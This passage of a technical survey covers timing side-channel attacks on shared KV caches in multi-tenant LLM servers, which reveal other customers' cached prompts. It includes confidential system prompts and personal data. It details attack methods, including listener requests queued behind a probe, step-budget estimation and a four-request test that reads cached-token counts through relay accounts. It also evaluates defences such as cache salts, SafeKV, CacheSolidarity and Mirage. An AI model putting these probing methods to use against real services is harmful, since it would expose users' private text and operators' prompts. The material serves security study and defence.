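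An attacker who can guess a whole prompt in advance avoids most of these difficulties. In *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, obormot (2026) tried five candidates for a 619-token system prompt, once each, on a rented vLLM server. The right candidate took 76 milliseconds and the others took 133 to 136. One wrong candidate named the right company but had the wrong policy for escalating complaints, and it was no faster than a prompt about an unrelated company. obormot considers recovery from scratch infeasible. That is reasonable for unpredictable text in 16-token blocks, but PromptPeek's results show that recovery is feasible when a server matches single tokens.

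## Defences that separate or disguise a shared cache

An operator can stop customers from sharing cached text, or let them share it and try to hide the difference in response time.

### Cache salts

The simplest defence gives every account its own cache salt. In vLLM, each 16-token block of cached text has a key, and a request can reuse a block only if it produces the same key. As Sun and Xiao explain, the server computes a block's key by hashing its tokens together with the key of the block before it. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, the salt goes into the hash of the first block:

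key₁ = hash(salt, tokens 1 to 16)
key₂ = hash(key₁, tokens 17 to 32)
key₃ = hash(key₂, tokens 33 to 48)

If two customers send the same 48 tokens, one with the salt "7f3a" and the other with "c209", their first cache keys differ because the salts differ. Each later key includes the one before it, so the remaining keys differ too, and neither customer can hit the other's blocks. The salt affects only the keys, so the model's answer stays the same.

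Salts block both membership tests and reconstruction between accounts, and the operator doesn't have to judge which text is private or which customer is suspicious. The operator has to assign the salts or keep them secret, because anyone who can send another account's salt shares its cache. vLLM added salts after the timing leak was disclosed as CVE-2025-46570, but they are optional.

The price is all reuse between accounts, including reuse of public text. (Adding the salt after the public part of a prompt would keep that part shared.)

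### What separate caches cost

Suppose 200 companies use the same coding assistant, which puts 8,192 tokens of instructions before every request, and each company sends five requests before its cache entry expires. At this length, Shewale and colleagues measured a median wait of 345 milliseconds without cache reuse and 53 milliseconds with it.

| | One shared cache | A cache per company |
|---|---|---|
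| Requests that compute the instructions | 1 | 200 |
| Requests that reuse them | 999 | 800 |
| Instruction tokens computed | 8,192 | 1,638,400 |
| Average wait for the first token | 53 ms | 111 ms |
| Memory for the stored instructions | 1.1 GB | 215 GB |

The memory figures assume a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, which stores 65,536 two-byte numbers per token. Two H100 processors could not hold 215 GB, so the server would have to delete some copies early, which would turn some of the 800 hits into misses. If each company sent only one request, there would be no hits and the average wait would be 345 milliseconds.

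In practice, the delay caused by separating caches depends on how much text users' prompts have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found reuse rates between users of 9, 25 and 63 per cent in three collections of prompts. The table shows how much longer users waited for the first token when each had a separate cache.

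| Model and workload | Extra wait | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, overlapping prompts | 2–9% | Chu and colleagues |
| Llama-2-70B, overlapping prompts | 8–39% | Chu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, public instructions | 44–46% | Yan and Zhang |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, long chats | 50% | Chu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, long chats | 118% | Chu and colleagues |

Load matters as well. When Yan and Zhang had 64 customers share one opening on Llama-3-8B, separate caches raised the wait only from 86 to 88 milliseconds at 8 requests per second. At 16 requests per second they raised it from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds, because the repeated prefill used up the processor's capacity and requests had to queue. Yan and Zhang express the loss of capacity as

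capacity with sharing / capacity without = 1 + hp / w,

where w is the average work per request with sharing, p is the work of computing the shared opening, and h is the fraction of requests that have to repeat it. In another test, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests with sharing, which means that repeated prefill added about 60 per cent to the work.

### Why random delays average out

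An operator could keep one shared cache and add a random delay to every reply, but, as Kocher pointed out, an attacker can make up for this by measuring more. The average of k independent delays varies √k times less than a single delay, while the gap between hits and misses stays the same. If the delays follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the gap is s, an attacker who sets a threshold halfway between the two averages has

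advantage = 2Φ(s√k / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a gap of 20 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, the advantage is 0.08 for one timing, 0.68 for 100 and 0.95 for 400.

Averaging works best on text that an application sends with every request, because that text returns to the cache each time the attacker clears it.

Averaging doesn't help an attacker if cache hits take exactly as long as misses, but some misses are very slow. Chu and colleagues point out that, to defeat common statistical tests, the operator might have to delay hits until they take nearly as long as the slowest misses. Customers would then lose most of the speed they gain from caching.

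### SafeKV: isolating private text

SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, relies on software to recognise private text. It isolates the cache blocks that contain such text and lets all users share the rest.

Each new block starts out private and carries a label with the account that created it. A background process then checks the text in up to three stages:

1. Fixed rules pick out email addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and any words the operator has listed.
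2. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, checks for private information that the rules can't match, such as an email address spelled out in words.
3. If the small model is unsure, the main model checks the text together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8 per cent of requests get this far.

Blocks that pass the checks become shareable. When a request reaches another account's private block, the server stops reusing the cache and computes the rest of the prompt. The checks don't delay replies, but no other account can reuse a block until its checks finish.

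On short prompts in four languages, the rules alone were right 37 to 39 per cent of the time, and the small model about 97 per cent. On longer prompts with more context, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed above 90 per cent. But the main model checks only the cases that the small model classifies with low confidence, so private text that the small model labels as non-private with high confidence goes straight into the shared cache.

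As a safeguard against such mistakes, SafeKV monitors how many different users hit each shared block:

reuse diversity ratio = number of users / number of hits.

A block with 40 hits from 30 customers has a ratio of 0.75, while one with 20 hits from a single attacker has a ratio of 0.05. Chu and colleagues give two conflicting rules for using this ratio. One makes a block private again when its ratio stays low, and the other does so when the ratio rises on a block that previously had only one user. Their experiment used the low-ratio rule, which stopped the attacker from distinguishing hits from misses, but only after the attacker had timed several hits. An attacker who spread the probes over many accounts would keep the ratio high.

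Chu and colleagues tested SafeKV with six models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, on eight Nvidia H20 processors. An attacker repeatedly timed guesses at prompts containing personal data. In more than 94 per cent of the measurement periods, on average, the attacker could not reliably tell cache hits from misses.

In long chats, SafeKV increased the wait over full sharing by 12 per cent on Qwen3-235B-A22B and 34 per cent on DeepSeek-R1, while separate caches increased it by 50 and 118 per cent. Across the workloads, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches. But when all users had the same system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, it was slightly slower than a simpler rule that shares the system prompt and isolates everything else. An operator whose customers' prompts have little else in common could use that rule without a classifier.

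*CacheSolidarity* reimplemented SafeKV on vLLM because the original code was not public. This version missed about 3 per cent of the prompts with secrets, including indirect ones such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Its small model took 1.8 seconds on average in the security test, partly because it had to write a structured report. Chu and colleagues had measured at most 125 milliseconds. A busy server may delete a block before it becomes shareable.

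### CacheSolidarity: cutting reuse short

*CacheSolidarity*, published in March 2026, describes a defence that assumes an attacker has to reuse the opening of someone else's prompt and then try different continuations. Customers can therefore share an opening, but once two of them have used it, the server restricts sharing of what follows. It does this without examining the text.

The server stores two things with each block: the account that created it, and a flag. Suppose Anna, Ben and an attacker all use a clinic's assistant:

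1. Anna's prompt consists of block A (the clinic's instructions), block B (the start of a form) and block C (her details). The server records her as the owner of all three.
2. Ben sends A and B, followed by his own details. He reuses A and B, and the server flags B because another customer has now used it.
3. The attacker sends A, B and a correct guess at C. Since B has a flag and the attacker doesn't own C, the server computes C again. The correct guess takes as long as a wrong one.
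4. Anna sends another request and can still reuse all three blocks.

If the attacker arrives before Ben, a correct first guess hits the cache. A wrong first guess reuses A and B, so the server flags B and the attacker's later guesses fail. The researchers acknowledge the gap for first guesses. A secret in a prompt's first block is also unprotected, because no earlier block can carry the flag.

They estimated the size of both gaps on four public collections of prompts, using BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to guess the hidden words. Between 0.01 and 1.35 per cent of prompts had a secret in the first block, and BERT guessed between 1.5 and 5 per cent of secrets on its first try. The reported protection rate of 96.12 per cent is 100 minus the averages of these two figures, 0.64 and 3.24. A model that guessed better than BERT would lower this rate. Someone who already has the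 whole text doesn't have to guess, so CacheSolidarity offers little protection against membership tests.

The researchers tested CacheSolidarity's performance on vLLM with ten models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Ten users, one of them an attacker, sent 100 requests each. Compared with separate caches, CacheSolidarity increased cache reuse by up to 70 per cent and cut latency by up to 30 per cent. Its average performance over five workloads was within 5 to 10 per cent of full sharing. The remaining loss occurs when honest customers' prompts continue with the same public text after a flagged block. The checks take 0.007 milliseconds per request.

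An optional component turns the protection off when cache hits and misses take a similar time, as they do on a busy server. It uses the request rate and prompt length to estimate how much the distributions of hit and miss times overlap, and it stops protection when the overlap reaches a limit the operator sets. In a test on Llama-2-13B, no attack succeeded when that limit was about 60 per cent or higher. The researchers recommend 80 to 100 per cent for medical or legal services. However, an attacker who can average several timings may still find a difference, because the overlap describes single timings.

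### Mirage: making hits look like misses

Mirage (Yan and Zhang, November 2026) lets all customers reuse cached text, including private text, and delays replies only when someone appears to be guessing what the cache contains.

They argue that reconstruction always requires many guesses after the same opening. If the unknown text contains H bits of information and each probe reveals at most C bits, an attacker who wants to be certain of the text needs at least

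k ≥ H / C

probes. In one of their tests, the next token was one of 467 candidates. If all were equally likely, H would be log₂ 467, or about 8.9 bits, so the attacker would need at least nine yes-or-no answers. The actual number is much higher, because each probe tests only one candidate. Trying them in random order takes about 234 probes on average. Honest users, Yan and Zhang argue, don't send so many different continuations of one private opening.

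Mirage therefore keeps a score for each private opening and each registered user. With the default settings, a continuation that the server hasn't seen before changes the score to

new score = old score × 0.995ᵗ + 1,

where t is the number of seconds since the last update. The first continuation brings the score to 1, and its reply goes out without delay. A second one soon afterwards brings it to almost 2, which is over the limit of 1, and Mirage starts delaying replies. The score then takes about 138 seconds without new continuations to fall back to 1. Sending exactly the same prompt again doesn't count. The scores are stored separately from the KV cache, so an attacker can't reset them by filling the cache with unrelated requests.

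Mirage estimates from recent misses how long a slow miss of the same length would take, then delays every token of a hit by the same amount to match. Suppose the tokens of a hit are ready after 150, 180 and 210 milliseconds, and the target for the first token is 418. Mirage adds 268 milliseconds to each, sending them at 418, 448 and 478. If it delayed only the first token, all three would go out together at 418 milliseconds, and the burst would reveal the hit. Mirage also sends replies to simultaneous probes in random order, which defeats attacks that rely on the order of service. The processor still saves the work of prefill and can serve other customers during the delay.

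Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on SGLang with 500 medical prompts assembled from public data. The table shows the share of targets that three published attacks recovered at the largest number of guesses tested, first without a defence and then with Mirage.

| Model | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.4% → 0.2% | 59.4% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4% → 0.0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 81.8% → 0.0% |
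| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6.2% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 67.6% → 0.0% |

Separate caches kept every attack at or below 1 per cent, and Yan and Zhang's version of SafeKV kept them at or below 2 per cent.

They also trained classifiers to tell delayed hits from misses. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hit above a random miss (0.5 is chance). With 20 timings of each candidate, the AUC was 0.96 without a defence and 0.53 with Mirage. A classifier that used only the gaps between tokens reached 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, so some signal remains. Delaying hits to match typical misses instead of slow ones added less delay but raised the AUC from 0.53 to 0.67.

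On public prompts, Mirage raised the median wait from 54.4 to 55.2 milliseconds. A single request for private text on Llama-3-8B took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without a defence, and 418 milliseconds during an attack. In the test with 64 customers at 16 requests per second, the wait was 611 milliseconds with Mirage and 1,777 with SafeKV, which had isolated the shared text because it was private. Yan and Zhang did not test models larger than 14 billion parameters or models spread over several processors.

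Honest users can trigger the delay too. Mirage treats a doctor who asks two different questions about one patient's record in quick succession the same as an attacker making two guesses. Keeping one score for all users makes this much worse. In a stress test of that setting, Mirage delayed 93 per cent of legitimate requests, raising their wait from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Separate scores stop users from triggering delays for one another, but they would let an attacker with 100 registered accounts make 100 guesses without a delay.

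Yan and Zhang acknowledge that Mirage doesn't hide the first probe. If the most likely diagnosis has a probability of 20 per cent, one undelayed guess will confirm it in 20 per cent of cases. A membership test needs only one probe, so by default Mirage doesn't prevent it. The operator can delay the first request as well, but then every legitimate first request for private text on Llama-3-8B takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

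An attacker could also wait for the score to fall between guesses. In a simulation, this method recovered 76.5 per cent of targets, assuming that the victim's text stayed cached for hours and that the attacker's own probes never interfered. Yan and Zhang consider this unrealistic because a busy server would delete the text sooner. That argument is weaker for providers that keep cached text for up to 24 hours.

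Mirage delays the reply to a probe, but a cache hit still frees the processor sooner, which can speed up the requests queued behind the probe. Sun and Xiao used this effect to detect cache hits without timing the probe itself.

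## Detecting a cache hit from the requests queued behind it

Sun and Xiao's attack, published in November 2026, tests for membership and needs only a few ordinary accounts. The attacker sends a probe that begins with the candidate text, along with several requests, called listeners, that contain random text. The attacker can tell from the arrival times of the listeners' replies whether the probe hit the cache. The attack works even if the victim is offline, as long as the text is still in the cache.

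### How a server divides its work into steps

A serving program such as vLLM works in steps. In each step it picks a batch of requests, runs the model once over their tokens, and sends out the output. A budget limits the number of tokens per step. Each reply in progress uses one token of the budget, and the rest goes to waiting prompts in order of arrival. If a prompt doesn't fit in what is left, the server processes part of it and begins the next step with the remainder. While any request is waiting, each step starts as soon as the previous one ends.

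All ten serving engines that Sun and Xiao surveyed work in steps and, by default, admit requests in order of arrival. Most have a default budget between 768 and 16,384 tokens. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide, a small budget such as 2,048 keeps long prompts from slowing replies in progress, while a larger one shortens the wait for the first token. The guide recommends more than 8,192 for the highest throughput.

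When a probe hits the cache, the server has less to process, so every request queued behind the probe finishes sooner by the same amount of time. Sun and Xiao tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on an otherwise idle vLLM server with one Nvidia L40S GPU. When 1,024 tokens of the probe were in the cache, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

### How 16 tokens can delay a reply by a whole step

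The attacker can magnify a small saving by choosing the request lengths. Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens. The probe consists of a 16-token candidate text and 48 random tokens, the first listener is 2,000 tokens long, and the second is 2,048.

| Step | If the probe hits | If the probe misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probe: 48; listener 1: 2,000 | Probe: 64; listener 1: 1,984 |
| 2 | Listener 2: 2,048 | Listener 1: 16; listener 2: 2,032 |
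| 3 | – | Listener 2: 16 |

After a hit, the probe and the first listener exactly fill one step. After a miss, they need 2,064 tokens, so the listener's last 16 tokens go into the second step, and its reply can't start until that step ends. Those 16 tokens push 16 tokens of the second listener into the third step, and so on for any further listeners of 2,048 tokens.

In an experiment with eight listeners, the first seven finished 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier after a hit, the length of a full step. The last finished only about 30 milliseconds earlier, because the extra step after a miss contained just its final 16 tokens. Timing the listeners gave an advantage of 0.987 with a single probe, compared with 0.07 from the probe's own response time.

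The simplest version of the attack uses four requests. The first contains 4,096 random tokens and keeps the processor busy for two steps while the probe and two listeners arrive. The first listener's reply started about 153 milliseconds after the first request's reply if the probe hit the cache, and 304 to 309 milliseconds after if it missed. The advantage was 0.985 to 0.989 for cached texts of 16 to 2,048 tokens.

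The attacker needs to know the budget, but can measure it on an idle server by sending many requests of the same length at once. If each has 100 tokens and the first tokens of 20 replies arrive together, the budget is about 2,000 tokens. Sun and Xiao's first formula for estimating the budget gave values that were too low, but in all eight tests their second was accurate to within the length of one request.

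A cache hit also speeds up replies already in progress. When Sun and Xiao sent a probe while 16 other replies were streaming, the next six tokens of those replies arrived 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner after a hit than after a miss, depending on the length of the cached text. Listeners also worked on SGLang, with an advantage of 0.957 to 0.983 for texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens.

### Counting listeners on a busy server

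On a busy server, other customers' requests take up part of each step, so the arrival time of one listener's reply is not enough to detect a cache hit. The attacker instead counts how many listeners finish in each step, which is possible because all the prompts that the server finishes reading in one step get their first tokens together.

Suppose replies in progress use 48 tokens of every step, which leaves 2,000 for the attacker. If each listener has 200 tokens, ten listeners finish in each step. The attacker places a probe with a 1,000-token candidate in the middle of the queue. If the candidate is cached, the probe takes up almost no space and the replies keep arriving in groups of ten. On a miss, the candidate fills half a step, so one group has only five listeners. If the candidate is longer than a whole step, the attacker looks for extra steps between the groups.

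The requests queued behind the candidate text have to be several times shorter than it is, so testing a shorter text takes more requests. Sun and Xiao used 20 requests to test for a 4,096-token text, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens. Each test used about 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens, which would cost three to four cents at $1.75 per million tokens.

The count can go wrong if someone else's request enters the queue among the listeners. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the probability that none arrives within w seconds is

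P(no interruption) = e^(−λw).

At half of the test server's capacity, λ was as low as 2.27. The attacker can send the 51 requests that matter for a 1,024-token text so quickly that w is about 0.098 seconds, which gives an 80 per cent chance of no interruption. Spreading the requests over a second would reduce that chance to about 10 per cent. But most interruptions are harmless. In a later analysis, interrupting requests whose length the attacker could confuse with the candidate's caused an error in 24 of 44 cases, while those of other lengths did so in 3 of 180.

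Sun and Xiao simulated other customers by replaying recorded conversation traffic from Microsoft Azure. In their first run, the advantage for 256-token texts was as low as 0.50 because they hadn't put enough work at the end of the queue to fill the last step. They corrected this for a second run, then repeated that run with every setting fixed. In both later runs, the advantage was between 0.98 and 1 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens at loads up to half of capacity. Using the probe's own response time instead gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity, because queueing delays hid the difference between a hit and a miss.

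At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had already deleted the victim's text, which happened in 26 to 32 per cent of trials when its memory was nearly full. At 90 per cent of capacity or more, the attacker's requests and the other traffic together overloaded the server.

### How often a positive answer is right

Even an attack with an advantage of 0.98 can produce many false positives when few of the candidates are in the cache. In an analysis after the runs, Sun and Xiao counted doubtful readings as "not cached". The attacker then answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials with a hit and in 1 of 782 trials with a miss. The true false-positive rate is uncertain because there was only one false positive, but it is below 0.61 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

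Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are cached. The attacker will correctly flag about 99 of these and wrongly flag up to 0.61 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 60. The probability that a flagged candidate is cached is therefore at least 99 / (99 + 60), or 0.62. If only 10 of the 10,000 are cached, the attacker will flag about 10 correctly and up to 61 wrongly, and the minimum falls to 0.14. If the attacker wrongly flags uncached candidates at the observed rate of 1 in 782, the two probabilities are 0.89 and 0.44.

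These figures are for an attacker with a direct connection to the server. Sun and Xiao also tested an attacker on another machine, with a proxy handling encryption in front of the server, which is closer to how a commercial service works. The advantage was still 0.88 to 0.98 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but the false-positive rate rose to 2.5 to 2.9 per cent. If one candidate text in 100 were cached, at most about 29 per cent of positive answers would be right. Sun and Xiao did not find the cause of the extra errors.

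The attack works best when there are only a few candidates. In another test, a victim put questions to an application that looked up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and inserted them into the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to identify which of four candidate passages came first. The attacker was right 97 per cent of the time when the server was idle and 85 per cent when it was at half capacity, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

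### Several servers and larger processors

The table shows the advantage in larger systems at a quarter and at half of capacity. Every row except the last used Llama-3.1-8B, and the servers used L40S processors unless the table lists another.

| System | Text length (tokens) | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests sent to the one with the cached text | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
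| Four servers, requests sent to the one with the cached text | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, requests sent to each in turn, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four servers, requests sent to each in turn, one probe per server | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Two servers with RTX PRO 6000 processors | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One server with an H100 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on two RTX PRO 6000 processors | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

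Sending requests to each server in turn weakens a single probe, but, like random spreading, it costs honest customers cache hits too.

Larger processors make short texts harder to detect because vLLM allows more tokens per step on them. The default on the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100 is 8,192 tokens, so a 1,024-token text takes up an eighth of a step. For texts of that length, the advantage on the RTX PRO 6000 was at most 0.45. The attacker also has to send more text to fill the steps. With the 70-billion-parameter model, each test used 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, and at half of capacity this traffic pushed the victim's text out of the cache in 37 to 54 per cent of trials.

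Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, so they don't know the budget, the routing or how long the cached text would survive on one. Requests arriving out of order could also weaken the attack. When two front-end programs passed requests to one server, the attacker's requests got out of order and the advantage for a 1,024-token text dropped to 0.38. Leaving 30 milliseconds between groups of listeners restored it to 0.93. Sun and Xiao didn't measure reordering over the internet.

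### Testing the published defences

Gu and colleagues suggested in their audit that providers delay cache hits until they look like misses. Sun and Xiao considered an ideal version of this defence, in which the probe's reply reveals nothing. Their attack never uses that reply, so its advantage stayed at 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

A provider could also add a random delay to every reply, including the listeners'. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) simulated normally distributed delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, where a hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. The delays cut the success rate of a simulated timing attack from 100 to less than 1 per cent. They supplement Addagada's main defence, a separate salt for each customer, which also stops Sun and Xiao's attack because one customer's probe can never hit another's text.

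Listeners need much longer delays because a miss can hold them up by a whole step, and the attacker can average over several of them. Suppose the attacker compares k listeners in the step before the probe's with k listeners in the step after it. If a miss widens the gap between the two groups by s, and the server's own timing varies little, the attacker's advantage is at least

2Φ(s√k / (2√2 σ)) − 1,

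where σ is the standard deviation of the delays and Φ is the normal probability used earlier for random delays. With a step of 156 milliseconds, σ = 20 and one listener on each side, this is 0.994. To bring it down to 0.1 with eight listeners on each side, σ would have to be about eight times the gap, or 1.2 seconds.

When Sun and Xiao added Addagada's delays to the timings they had recorded on an idle server, the advantage stayed above 0.98 for cached texts of at least 1,024 tokens, and for a 16-token text when the listeners exactly filled the steps. It fell to 0.67 for a 256-token text with ordinary listeners, where the gap was only 10 milliseconds. They also tried exponentially distributed delays, usually short but occasionally very long, which had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to reduce the advantage to 0.1.

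SafeKV and other defences that let customers share only harmless text don't change the timing, so an attacker can still detect any shared text. Defences that react to suspicious behaviour act too late if the attacker needs only one probe. A provider could look for the burst of requests, but some honest customers also send batches of long documents and ask for one token of output, for example to sort them into categories. An attacker can imitate such a customer and hide the candidate in one of the documents.

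Sun and Xiao also tested the public code of CacheSolidarity, which records who owns each block and puts a flag on it once a second customer has used it. The defence deliberately leaves the first hit between customers unprotected, and the attacker detected this hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags gave the attacker a second way in. Suppose an attacker uses one account to store blocks A, B and C, where B contains the candidate text:

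- If the victim then sends A and B followed by something else, the server flags B. When the attacker sends all three blocks from a second account, the server has to compute C again.
- If the victim never sends B, it has no flag, and the second account can reuse C.

In this example, a slower reply shows that the victim sent the text. Sun and Xiao detected such differences with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, after fixing a bug that left old flags on reused blocks. *CacheSolidarity* proves that, apart from first hits and hits on a prompt's first block, an attacker learns nothing about the data in other customers' blocks. But the proof compares only caches with the same flags, so it doesn't cover what the flags reveal.

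CacheSolidarity's option to turn protection off on a busy server is also risky. It does so when the response times of hits and misses overlap by more than a limit set by the operator. If the best advantage an attacker can get from those times is 0.1, they overlap by 90 per cent, so a limit of 80 per cent would turn protection off. Listeners can still reveal a hit under these conditions. Sun and Xiao couldn't test this option because it is missing from the public code.

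### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao prove that no defence can completely prevent this leak while letting customers benefit from each other's cached text. A customer can benefit only through something the service returns, such as a faster reply or a lower bill. If that benefit depends on what another customer sent, the first customer can use it to find out what that was.

Let ε be the largest advantage that the provider allows anyone within its rate limits to get from one probe. Suppose Ben sends a text that k other accounts have also sent. The proof replaces the text in those accounts' requests with random text of the same length, one account at a time. Each replacement can change the probability of anything Ben observes by at most ε, because otherwise Ben could detect it with a larger advantage than the provider allows. After k replacements, the probability has changed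 by at most kε, and nobody shares the text with Ben any more. If the benefit is a reduction in waiting time and no wait can exceed R, then

average benefit to Ben ≤ R × k × ε.

If 20 other accounts have sent the text, ε is 0.001 and the longest wait is one second, sharing can save Ben at most 1,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 20 milliseconds on average. If ε is zero, sharing can't save him any time.

The bound is much weaker for text that many customers send. With 1,000 other accounts, it allows a saving of a full second, so it doesn't rule out sharing popular text with very little leakage. A provider could try to do this by sharing a text only after a secret random number of accounts have sent it. If that number is between 1 and 100, a single sender determines whether the text is shared in only about one case in 100. However, Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker with 100 accounts could send the text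 from all of them to ensure it is shared. If the attacker knows when the victim will send a request, listeners queued behind that request can then reveal whether it hits the cache.

The theorem applies only to customers within the rate limits that ε assumes. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the savings to larger customers while hiding them from everyone else. Their theorems also exclude mixture-of-experts models, in which a step's duration can depend on the text's content. The attack worked on one such model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with an advantage of 0.95 to 1 at up to half of capacity.

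### Sharing a cache without leaking anything

In theory, a provider can reach zero leakage by keeping all the savings from cache sharing for itself. Sun and Xiao describe a server that follows the timing of a simulated schedule in which customers never share cached text. In the 16-token example, the simulated schedule always follows the right-hand column of the table. If the probe hits, the real server processes 48 of its tokens instead of 64, then waits until the simulated step would have ended before it sends any replies. Every customer therefore sees the same timing as with separate caches. The provider saves some computation and electricity, but can't use the spare time to serve anyone sooner.

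The proof assumes a single server that releases replies at exactly the right moment. It also assumes that a request's output never depends on which other requests share its batch, which vLLM 0.26 does not guarantee.

The provider also has to know how long the skipped work would have taken. If it isn't sure, it has to extend every step that might contain a hit to its longest possible duration. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 per cent of a 156-millisecond step, or about 1.6 milliseconds. A 1,024-token hit saves 68 milliseconds once, so if every step might contain a hit, the waiting uses up that saving after about 44 steps, or seven seconds. Sun and Xiao calculate that this takes 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on the level of uncertainty. The waiting continues after that and reduces the server's capacity. More frequent hits don't make up for this loss, because the time they save can't be used to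 serve anyone sooner.

Even the pauses can leak information, because a processor runs faster after sitting idle. Sun and Xiao simulated the main calculations of such a server and gave each step a fixed deadline. When the deadlines had no safety margin, an attacker could detect hits with an advantage of 0.98, because fewer steps missed their deadlines after a pause. A 5 per cent margin removed the signal in one experiment but not in a repeat.

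### What this means for Mirage

Yan and Zhang present it as a strength of Mirage that the processor keeps serving other customers at full speed while the gateway delays a reply. That is why waits stayed short in their test with 64 customers. But the saving that shortens other customers' waits is the same one that listeners detect. Under the rules Yan and Zhang tested, Mirage would have no reason to delay the listeners, because they contain random text and don't begin with the victim's private opening. (An operator can also have Mirage monitor every request to a service. That might delay the listeners as well and weaken the signal.)

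Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unclear how well listeners would work against Mirage in practice. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because when 63 other customers share a text, it doesn't rule out even the largest possible benefit once ε reaches 1/63, or about 0.016.

The two papers also deal with different attacks. Yan and Zhang want to prevent reconstruction, which takes many probes, and by default they do not delay the first one. An attacker who needs only one probe can time its reply on a quiet server. Listeners would help the attacker on a busy server, where the probe's own time reveals little, or if the operator sets Mirage to delay the first request too. That setting is meant to stop membership tests, but it would not hide the time saved by a cache hit from requests further back in the queue.

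Listeners could also weaken Mirage's protection against reconstruction. Yan and Zhang prove that an attacker who wants to be certain of a text containing H bits of information needs at least

k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

probes, where N is the number of undelayed probes and δ is the most information, in bits, that a delayed probe can reveal. They estimate δ at about 0.06. For their test with 467 equally likely candidates, H is 8.9 bits, so with one undelayed probe the attacker would need at least 133. The estimate of δ covers only what the attacker can learn from the probe's own reply. If listeners revealed close to one bit per probe, the minimum would fall back to about nine.

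Sun and Xiao did not try to reconstruct prompts, and their method is poorly suited to doing so on a busy server. To recover a prompt block by block on vLLM, the attacker must detect when one more 16-token block matches. With the listeners they used on the L40S, the count is proven reliable only for differences of about 144 tokens or more, and shorter listeners could reduce this only to about 34. On an idle server, the four-request version can detect a single block, but the attacker would still have to guess all 16 tokens at once, and the victim's text would have to stay in the cache throughout the search.

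## Resellers that send many customers through one account

A relay gives each customer a key, measures their usage, picks a provider for each request and pays the provider's bill. When it forwards a request, it usually replaces the customer's key with its own. The provider therefore receives all the requests from one account and keeps them in one cache. Two customers who know nothing about each other then share a cache, as two colleagues at one company would, and either can test what the other has sent.

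Relays carry a lot of traffic. OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one API, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. Fahey's audit of OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks also tested all three through OpenRouter. *KeyPooling* (Sun and colleagues, August 2026) investigated where relays lose track of which customer sent a request.

### Reading the cache from the usage report

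An attacker at a relay can often read the number of cached tokens in the reply instead of timing the reply. In an example that OpenAI published when it introduced caching, the prompt has 2,006 tokens and 1,920 of them are cached. OpenAI rounds the cached count down to a multiple of 128 on its older models but reports the exact number for GPT-5.6 and later.

Network jitter, queues and delays that a provider adds to disguise cache hits don't affect this count. Sun and colleagues also had 380 response times from non-streamed replies, but these hardly distinguished hits from misses (AUC 0.518). Removing the count would not solve the problem as long as the discount still appears on the customer's bill.

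### The four-request test

Sun and colleagues tested relays with two accounts, which they call Alice and Bob. P is a long random text that nobody else could have sent, and h is the number of cached tokens the provider reports after a cache hit.

| Request | Cached tokens if Alice and Bob share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice sends P | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Bob sends P | h | 0 |
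| 3. Alice repeats P | h | h |
| 4. Bob sends an unrelated random text | 0 | 0 |

The pattern [0, h, h, 0] means that Bob read something Alice had stored, while [0, 0, h, 0] means that the provider cached P but Bob could not reach Alice's copy. Alice sends a second request because Bob would also get a zero if the provider had never cached P, had already deleted it or had sent the two requests to different servers. If her second request also returns a zero, the test is inconclusive. The unrelated text is included to check that the provider doesn't report cached tokens for everything Bob sends.

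A real attacker needs only Bob's first request. P could be a competitor's confidential system prompt, in which case a hit shows that someone is using it. P could also be a document, or a supposedly leaked prompt that the attacker wants to verify. At a relay with few customers, a hit also narrows down who sent the text.

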